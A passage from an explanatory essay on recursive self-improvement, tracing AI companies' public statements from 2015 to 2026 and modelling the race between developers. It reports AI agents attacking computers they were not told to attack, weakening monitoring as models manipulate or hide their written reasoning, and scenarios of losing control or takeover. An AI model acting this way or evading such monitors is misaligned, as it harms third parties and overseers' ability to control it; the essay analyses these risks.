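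The assessment weakens Naam's claim, made five weeks earlier, that there was no sign of acceleration. It does not contradict his claim about the strength of the loop, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed research up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a much bolder conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where he wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A single change of pace is very little to extrapolate from, because an increase from 1 to 1.9 fits many different curves.

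### Faster research or an explosion

If research permanently doubled in speed, ten years of progress would take five. An intelligence explosion requires research to keep speeding up because of what AI systems have contributed. METR's economists call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement" because some people use the latter for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth.

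Acceleration today is poor evidence of an explosion, because progress can speed up while AI takes over more of the research even if *r* is well below 1. Once AI does nearly all the work and there is no more human labour to replace, the pace begins to fall if *r* is below 1, unless the company adds more chips. If *r* is above 1, the pace keeps rising with the same number of chips, at least until the generation time stops shrinking or the software nears its limits.

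Companies keep buying chips, so nobody is likely to run that experiment cleanly. Researchers would instead have to estimate how much of each gain came from extra computing power and how much from better software, then check whether each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. METR's economists have published a list of further data that companies could release.

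Even with good data, it could be late before anyone can tell whether *s* is positive or negative. In the table above, two doublings take about 22 months when *s* is 0.3 and about 27 months when it is −0.3. That five-month gap would be hard to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's, although the first path leads to a thousandfold gain in under five years and the second takes thirty.

Smith doubts that the safety debate should depend on this question. Ord, who takes the question seriously and has written the mathematics, also warns against being reassured by a low *r*. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped, there would be no explosion, but companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

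## What AI companies have published about the idea since 2015

In early 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, published two blog posts about self-improving machines, which he thought people should fear. OpenAI, which he helped found later that year, now hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist thinks research aimed at self-improvement is the only way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic publish so much about the idea that readers can follow how their views have changed almost year by year.

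### Altman's posts of 2015

Altman (2015) wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He argued, as people on the forums had, that a machine would not need to hate people to wipe them out, because almost any goal could make use of the resources people use. He also repeated Yudkowsky's comparison between human and chimpanzee brains. Altman thought progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", though it might also be too gradual to notice. He found it hard to say whether the machines were ten years away or a hundred, because he considered recursive self-improvement so powerful.

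Altman called this progress "a double exponential function", arguing that chips and human-written programs improve exponentially and that self-improving software would too. But two exponentials multiplied together make an ordinary exponential. If chips and software each doubled every year, their combined power would quadruple every year, a fast but constant rate. In a double exponential, the growth rate must also grow exponentially, and he gave no reason to expect that.

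In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked all governments to regulate the technology, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because so much would depend on the first superhuman machine. He suggested that, past a certain point, regulators could allow development only on computers with no network connection and require a person to approve each round of self-improvement. He expected such rules, at most, to prevent accidents. He rejected the objection that they would give another country the lead, saying American companies were far ahead.

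Altman did not say who the good guys were, and he wanted governments to pick them. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI to run Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky also read drafts.

### OpenAI's founding announcement and Charter

OpenAI's founders did not mention self-improvement in their founding announcement of December 2015. They wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that nobody could predict when it would come. When it did, they wanted there to be a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They also wanted to spread the technology as widely as possible.

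Altman defended this plan in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, part of which the Future of Life Institute has reprinted. He thought that many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check, as ordinary people do now, and that the real danger was a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. This is hard to reconcile with his second post, because if the first superhuman machine matters more than all the others, the others cannot restrain it. Many AIs could keep each other in check only if the takeoff were slow enough that none of them got far ahead.

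Scott Alexander mocked the plan within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. The post opens with a story about a nuclear bomb that is easy to build but destroys a hemisphere if the builder gets any detail wrong. The world's elites celebrate the end of the nuclear monopoly by sending instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

By the time OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, it was placing more emphasis on leading AI development. It wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that around 2017 the company decided it needed far more computing power than planned, and saw this as the only way to stay at the frontier and influence AGI's effect on the world.

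In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI therefore did not claim that it had to build AGI itself, but it would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help.

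### Reasons for building it in 2023

Altman wrote about takeoff again in "Planning for AGI and beyond", published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. He said that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. He wanted AGI projects to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments.

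He also argued for starting soon. AGI could arrive soon or late and take off fast or slowly, and he and many of his colleagues thought soon and slow was the safest combination. The longer the world waits, the more chips there will be when someone finds the right method, and the more suddenly that method can be put to use. Good had made a similar case in 1959, when he hoped that early work on ordinary computers would lengthen the transition. The argument depends on the stock of chips staying small in the meantime, and AI companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars enlarging it.

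Three months later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed rules for the stage after AGI. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) calls for an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to audit every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It also suggests that the leading projects could agree to limit yearly growth in AI capability. It doesn't mention machines improving machines, though such a limit is an obvious remedy for an intelligence explosion.

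OpenAI's founders then gave two reasons for building the technology at all. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop. They argued that because the benefits are huge, the cost falls every year, and more and more groups are trying, a ban would need something like global surveillance, which might still fail. But the inspectors they proposed would also have to find every large project in the world, by tracking chips and electricity, and a system that could do that would make a ban much easier to enforce.

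In the same month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) finds it paradoxical that some of the people most actively pursuing the technology signed it.

That March, Anthropic had given a different reason for building AI. In "Core views on AI safety" it argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to these models, which most institutions can't afford to build. This argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and Anthropic based its forecast of rapid progress mainly on the steady gains from more computing power. It also said that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, it would gather the evidence and warn others, so that the world could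 try to prevent dangerous AI from being built.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a safety plan based on the feedback loop. It would build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it work on controlling superintelligence, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team assigned to the plan broke up within a year, but both companies still hope to use AI for this work.

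### Amodei on the instant singularity

In "Machines of Loving Grace", his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei rejected the most extreme form of the idea, that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days, which he called "the Singularity". He thought intelligence would run into limits, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments take time, data are scarce, factories have to be built, and people make laws and resist change. He also rejected the opposite view, that these limits would leave greater intelligence with little to contribute.

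His own forecast was a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thought it could exist as early as 2026 and might then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is the kind of tenfold speed-up without an explosion that Ord warns about.

Most of Amodei's examples concern why cures and factories would take time. They are less relevant to AI research, which needs no animals or clinical trials, though it does need chips and long training runs. A company could therefore reach superintelligence quickly even if medicine changed slowly. Amodei also wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries, so speed was already part of his case for safety.

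Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" had appeared a month earlier. He thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which would put it around 2030 to 2032. He implied the feedback loop in one sentence, predicting that AI systems would eventually be good enough to help make better next-generation systems. He stressed the danger that a shortage of computing power could make AI something that nations fight over and mostly the rich can use. His remedy was more chips and energy, whereas in 2015 he had proposed regulation.

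### A gentle singularity

In February 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said humanity was "on the event horizon". That June, Altman wrote in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman, a mathematician who doubts that AI is close to improving itself unaided, quotes both lines and takes the metaphor to mean a point of no return.

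Altman's evidence was much more modest than the metaphor. AI was helping scientists, including those who work on AI, to work faster, and he called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In 2015 he had described "going vertical" as a way for things to get out of control. Ten years later he wrote that technological progress is one smooth exponential, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, wherever the observer stands. This is true of exponentials, as Kurzweil's critics had pointed out, but it gives no reason to think that progress will stay exponential once machines do the research.

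Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same claim that July in a letter entitled "Personal Superintelligence". He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He called the improvement slow but undeniable, and gave no examples. He worried about who would direct superintelligence. Others in the industry, he wrote, wanted to use it centrally to automate all valuable work, while Meta would give each person a superintelligence to pursue their own goals. He briefly mentioned new safety concerns as a reason to be careful about which models to release openly.

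### How the companies define the danger

The essays are vague about when self-improvement becomes dangerous. The companies had to be more exact in their safety policies, which set out levels of ability that call for extra precautions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "critical" level of self-improvement. A model would reach it by becoming a superhuman research scientist, or by speeding up AI progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months. At that rate, an advance like the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, would take about four weeks. OpenAI said it would halt development at the critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements, and so possibly take more risk, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In its earlier Charter, OpenAI had given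 a careful rival as a reason to stop competing.

Anthropic set a lower threshold in the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The higher of its two levels for automated research was two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, made in one year. METR's October 2026 estimate that the pace had doubled used a later baseline and a different measure, so it does not show that Anthropic reached that level, but it is close enough to the level that the choice of measure matters.

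Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets its threshold at a system that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The company's researchers described the explosion most directly in a long paper on AGI safety, published earlier, in April 2025. They found it plausible that automated research would produce more and better AI systems, which would do still more research, in a runaway feedback loop. They treated this as an assumption for planning safety work and drew no conclusion about who ought to lead.

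A month later Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests algorithms. It had found a 23% faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so this was a real feedback loop, though a very weak one.

### Anthropic's documents of 2026

Early in 2026, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 19,000 words on the dangers of AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as complaining that talk of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 was often "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but also as saying that real danger was now much closer. He thought the feedback loop was already running, since AI wrote much of Anthropic's code, and that one generation of AI might build the next by itself in one or two years.

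He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would soon build it, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He proposed instead to deny them chips, which would give the democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to be more careful. Semafor summarized this as advice to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

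In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. He said he held this view reluctantly and doubted that society was ready.

Clark and Marina Favaro then wrote "When AI builds itself", which Anthropic published on 4 June. Much of it is data on how far the automation had gone. Anthropic gives each new model the same narrow, measurable task, which is to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

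The models were much less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic had picked moments when its researchers went wrong, the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

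Favaro and Clark described three possible futures:

- Progress stalls, and the world spends years absorbing today's AI. They thought this unlikely.
- AI does most of the research while people choose its direction, so that 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. They thought this was where the evidence pointed.
- AI systems build their successors, and the pace depends on computing power and on how efficiently the systems use it.

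In the third future, small faults in today's models might grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control. But the models might also solve the problem of control themselves, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. This repeats Good's hope that the machine will help people control it, and it has the same weakness.

Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one company would only change which company led, so they did not ask Anthropic to stop alone. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if there were a way to check that others had stopped too. They admitted that this would be hard, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and whoever cheated could take the lead. Because the condition is hard to meet, a company can make such an offer sincerely and never have to act on it.

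Amodei published a policy essay within a week. He wanted the government to require tests for four dangers, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

### From leading to pacing

By September, Amodei was asking for the slowdown he had thought untenable in January. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers they had no instructions to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

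He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law got in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believed that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

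Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf, a longtime critic of tech executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so a limit on every company's speed would suit it.

Amodei (2026) explained the theory behind Anthropic more fully in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had come to believe that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful company could lower the risk for everyone. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic sets an example and rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them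 to tell the other companies why they turned them down.

This claim is milder than the one in Claude's constitution, and rivals can test it by checking what they have copied. But Amodei also thinks that the example works best when Anthropic leads, that its leading speeds up the whole field, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. So he rejects the race between companies but accepts the one between countries. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants new laws to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, an outcome that Anthropic had treated in June as something the world might have to prepare for.

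### OpenAI's documents of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI announced two goals for automating research: an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. That December, it published a post on the dangers of recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI thought these dangers would be greater if researchers did not share what they knew.

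"Built to benefit everyone: our plan", which Altman and Pachocki published in June 2026, lists an automated researcher first among its three aims. The others are faster economic growth and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. But Zhao (2026), in a Chinese report for Wallstreetcn, points out that Altman and Pachocki also thought automating everything would be hollow and dangerous, and that they called for an international body that could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) noted that OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for selling shares on the day the plan was published.

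In early September OpenAI said it had met the first goal (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). It said its agents do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If all that work were as valuable as the researchers' own, OpenAI would get four times as much research done. The agents' work is probably less valuable, for the same reasons that eight times as much code did not make Anthropic eight times as productive.

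Pachocki published "An Alien Mind" at the same time. He had a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that progress could continue at its present speed until AI was improving itself. He wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards this because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He added that the company could have made its models better at mathematics with more effort, but considered self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent. Two days later, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

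Pachocki then distinguished what OpenAI was doing from what he thought researchers should do collectively. He did not think they should greatly speed up AI research, especially in the short term. The best reason he could find for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI. He warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

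He also gave a technical reason for slowing down. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, and it avoids training on that text so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. This method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages that do have to be supervised, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He concluded that no company had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

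Few company documents describe the problem this openly. Pachocki thinks everyone should slow down, but he directs research at what is most likely to speed everyone up, because a company that holds back alone falls behind. Amodei took much the same position in September.

### The joint paper of September 2026

Three weeks later Pachocki and Clark, who work for rival companies, published their joint warning with Hinton, Bengio and others, including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they all signed in a personal capacity, so the warning does not bind their employers.

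Chan and colleagues used Good's phrase in their title, and in one of their scenarios a year's worth of advances arrives within weeks. Tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. They acknowledged the uncertainty. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists what they thought might prevent an explosion: too few chips, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Naam and METR disagree about these same bottlenecks.

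They feared that AI would advance faster than society could adapt, that people would lose control of it, and that a small lead would become decisive. They worried about checks and balances within states and companies as well as between them, and wrote that even the expectation of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict. The fear of a decisive lead undermines the usual argument for leading, because if an intelligence explosion turned a few months' advantage into power over everyone else, a careful company or a democratic government in the lead would have that power too.

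Several of their remedies repeat earlier proposals, including Altman's in 2015 for computers cut off from networks and OpenAI's in 2023 for a limit on yearly growth. The authors added newer ones, such as reports on how much research AI does, a way to shut down high-stakes experiments, and tools for checking that other countries keep to an agreement. They wanted these in place early because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

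### Who names the explosion

Most company documents do not use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion". Some describe the process in other words, and others never mention it but recommend measures that make the most sense if it is coming.

| Document | Words for the process | How near it is | What the writers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's two posts, 2015 | Recursive self-improvement | Probably decades away | Regulation |
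| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | None | No date | To lead, or to help a careful leader |
| "Planning for AGI and beyond", 2023 | Takeoff | Ahead | An early start and a slow takeoff |
| "Governance of superintelligence", 2023 | None | Superintelligence perhaps within ten years | Inspectors and a limit on growth |
| "The Intelligence Age", 2024 | AI that helps make better AI | Some way off | More chips and energy |
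| "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024 | The Singularity, rejected in its instant form | Powerful AI perhaps by 2026 | A lead for democracies |
| "The Gentle Singularity", 2025 | Takeoff, "larval" self-improvement | Started | Safe AI that is cheap and widely shared |
| "Personal Superintelligence", 2025 | Systems improving themselves | Started, slowly | Superintelligence for each person |
| "When AI builds itself", 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Partly under way | A pause that others can verify |
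| "An Alien Mind", 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Within reach | To stay at the frontier, and shared slowdowns |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Starting to happen | A slower pace for everyone |
| Joint paper, 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Possible within a few years | Oversight and limits, prepared early |

In these accounts, self-improving AI moved from the distant future to the present, partly because AI improved and partly because the meaning of self-improvement broadened. In 2015 Altman meant software that could rewrite itself until it was out of control. By 2025 people using AI to do research a little faster counted as an early form of the same thing, so Altman's statement that "the takeoff has started" is a much weaker claim than it seems. No company claims to have achieved self-improvement under Anthropic's stricter definition, which requires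 full autonomy.

Altman called for regulation in 2015 and 2023, wrote mostly about abundance in 2024 and 2025, and returned to the idea of coordinated slowdowns in 2026. Anthropic's leaders said from the start that they might have to sound an alarm, but they asked for a slower pace only after they thought the loop had begun. OpenAI and Anthropic gave reasons to stay at the frontier throughout, and none of their calls for caution required them to fall behind.

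### Microsoft's code and the quarrel of November 2026

Microsoft has tried to set itself apart by promising AI with less autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division and co-founded DeepMind, wrote in November 2025 that he rejected the idea of a race to AGI and wanted a "humanist superintelligence" with limits on what it could do. In September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must put human control ahead of its own capability and of finishing the job. It must let people shut it down, and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

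Anthropic and OpenAI also say they want people to stay in control, but in November they disagreed about what this means. On 25 November, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. It also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-or-death decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said that humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

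Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic decisions, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story, which is second-hand evidence of what some employees believe. The two men who spoke up for human control both run competing AI projects.

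Amodei's distinction works well for cars but is harder to apply to AI research, where the task is to build the next model and whoever does it helps set that model's goals. OpenAI plans to hand much of this work to AI by 2028, and Anthropic has already handed over about a quarter of its own.

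## Does the case for a careful developer follow from the idea?

By September 2026 Amodei and Pachocki both wanted AI development to slow down, and both wanted their own companies to stay at the frontier. The guardian claim is the usual way to reconcile these two wishes. Companies seldom state all of it, but in its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whichever company abstains.
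2. Whoever leads will shape how it turns out.
3. Some developers are more careful than others.
4. A careful developer can stay at the frontier without losing its care.
5. By joining, it does not speed up the race by more than its care is worth.

If all five claims are true, a careful developer should take part. The argument for an intelligence explosion directly supports only the second, so someone can accept Good's and Chalmers's arguments and still think that Anthropic should not have been founded.

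### Would someone else build it anyway?

Amodei thinks that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is hard to dispute as a claim about one company, because if a developer with a three-month lead shut down, its rivals would reach the point where it stopped about three months later.

Companies that would each continue if their rivals did might still stop if they could all stop together. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, points out that an explosion becomes far more likely if companies choose to automate AI research, and that governments could pause the most powerful systems or require tests. Karpf argues that technology develops where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes which uses are profitable. The first premise, that rivals will continue, can also make itself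 true. If five companies each continue only because they expect the other four to, they are all right about their rivals, even though they might all have preferred to stop.

There is some evidence that people inside the companies would support a joint slowdown. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement for employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. But all except 18 of the signers worked for four American companies, and employees cannot commit their employers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. The most useful evidence on this premise would come from trying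 to arrange a slowdown, which could show, for example, whether China would accept inspections and how long a cheat could hide a large training run.

### Can care survive at the frontier?

A leading developer can shape the outcome by getting so far ahead that nobody catches up, or by setting an example that others follow. If its rivals stay a few months behind and ignore its example, its care protects people only until one of them releases a system with the same abilities. Evidence for the second premise would therefore include growing leads, or a record of rivals copying the leader's safety practices.

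Much of the evidence that some developers are more careful comes from the developers themselves. Amodei wrote in a statement on American leadership in AI that there are "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, provides an outside assessment. Its summer 2025 index ranked Anthropic first of seven companies, with a C+, and gave no company better than a D for its planning against existential risks. So some developers do seem more careful than others, though perhaps none is careful enough.

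Anthropic's record contains evidence on both sides of the fourth premise. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research, months before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. This restraint probably cost Anthropic a good deal, but it has not stopped the company from growing. Its annualised revenue later rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

More recently Anthropic has loosened its promises, and a limit is of little use if a company relaxes it shortly before reaching it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a charge by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if others did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) adds that the company removed limits that applied to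 self-improvement. By the autumn, Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress.

Anthropic can answer that if one company pauses, that only changes who leads. But the same answer applies to every precaution that takes time, so the reason for entering the race is also a reason to give up the care that justified entering. Anthropic is in the race, and Quartz took Amodei's own January essay to mean that nobody in the race can be relied on to slow it down, because the prize is so great.

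Critics also cite Anthropic's refusal to back a California safety bill until legislators removed some of its provisions. This is weaker evidence, because a milder bill may have had a better chance of becoming law, though the governor vetoed the amended bill anyway. A fairer test would be to list each precaution a company has taken, what the company gave up for it, and whether it kept the precaution once a rival caught up.

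### When entry stops paying

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that careless developers will build superintelligence in ten years, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that a careful developer is considering competing with them. It would have a one-in-four chance of finishing first, and if the timetable stayed at ten years, its system would carry a risk of only 10%. But its entry would make everyone hurry. Each year cut from the timetable would add two percentage points to every developer's risk, because researchers would have less time to learn how to control such a system.

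| Years lost through entry | Risk if the careful developer wins | Risk if another wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| 2 | 14% | 34% | 29% |
| 3 | 16% | 36% | 31% |
| 4 | 18% | 38% | 33% |

Without the careful developer the risk is 30%, so entry stops lowering the overall risk at two and a half years. In general, entry lowers the overall risk as long as the risk it adds for everyone is smaller than the entrant's chance of winning multiplied by the amount its care would reduce the risk if it won. Here that is a quarter of 20 percentage points, or five points.

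Because these quantities multiply, modest shortfalls in more than one of them sharply lower the break-even point. If competition halves the developer's care, raising its own risk from 10% to 20%, the break-even point falls from 30 months to 15. If its chance of winning is also one in ten instead of one in four, the break-even point falls to six months.

Amodei's race to the top strengthens the case for entering. If the entrant's example lowers every rival's risk by two points, the original break-even point rises from 30 months to 39. Even an entrant with no chance of winning could then bring the date forward by up to a year and still do some good. If rivals do copy Anthropic, this is a better argument for the company than the hope that it will finish first.

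Nobody can observe how long the race would have taken without Anthropic. If a careful company mainly hires people who would otherwise work for its rivals, it speeds up the race only a little. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, says that dozens of people who work on making AI more capable at Anthropic would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, Anthropic has added these people to the race. He concludes that its participation makes everyone's death both earlier and more likely. He gives no count or survey to support his claim about the staff, but a staff survey could test it.

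Rivals also react to a new developer. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI in 2022, shortly before OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. If the rumours influenced that decision, Anthropic helped to speed up its rival even though it had held back its own model out of caution.

### A model of the race

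In 2008 Carl Shulman had written under Yudkowsky's blog post that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival could be right. Five years later he helped to work out what happens when every competitor reasons this way. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race with these rules:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
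- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI.
- With probability *s* the winner's AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

A high *μ* means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. Each team lowers its safety until a further cut would cost it as much in extra danger as it would gain from a better chance of winning. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them settle on the same level:

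*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk is 67% with three teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, cuts these risks to zero, 33% and 60%. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects, sharing discoveries and building trust. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead would achieve most of this in one step.

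Adding teams can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams need to take big risks, and with many teams the winner is seldom weak. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. If *μ* is 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. A defender of new entrants would therefore have to show that capability matters far more than haste in AI, and that companies know little about one another's progress.

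The model's least expected result is that more information can raise the risk. With two teams and *μ* and *e* at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once both teams know their own and each other's capabilities. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Anthropic published data in September 2026 on how much of its research AI leads, and encouraged its competitors to do the same. In the model, such openness makes a race worse. But countries and companies also need information to check whether others are keeping an agreement to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

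All the teams in the model want the same things, so none is more careful than another by nature. Their care depends on their position in the race, which counts against the third and fourth premises. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival, with an enmity of 1, will choose a safety level of only 0.3, however responsible its founders are.

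Suppose two ordinary teams are racing with a risk of 50%, and a third joins that insists on complete safety. The third team wins only one race in 24, so the overall risk falls to about 48% if the other two don't change their behavior. If they cut their own safety as they would for any third competitor, the risk rises to about 66%. In this example, the rivals' reaction affects the risk much more than the new team's good intentions do.

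The model probably exaggerates the conflict between safety and speed. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested that developers have some incentive to be safe because their systems must work in the real world. Customers will not pay for an AI agent that deletes their files. This incentive gives developers a reason to fix faults that show up early and often, but it helps much less with a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

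### Why a fast explosion cuts both ways

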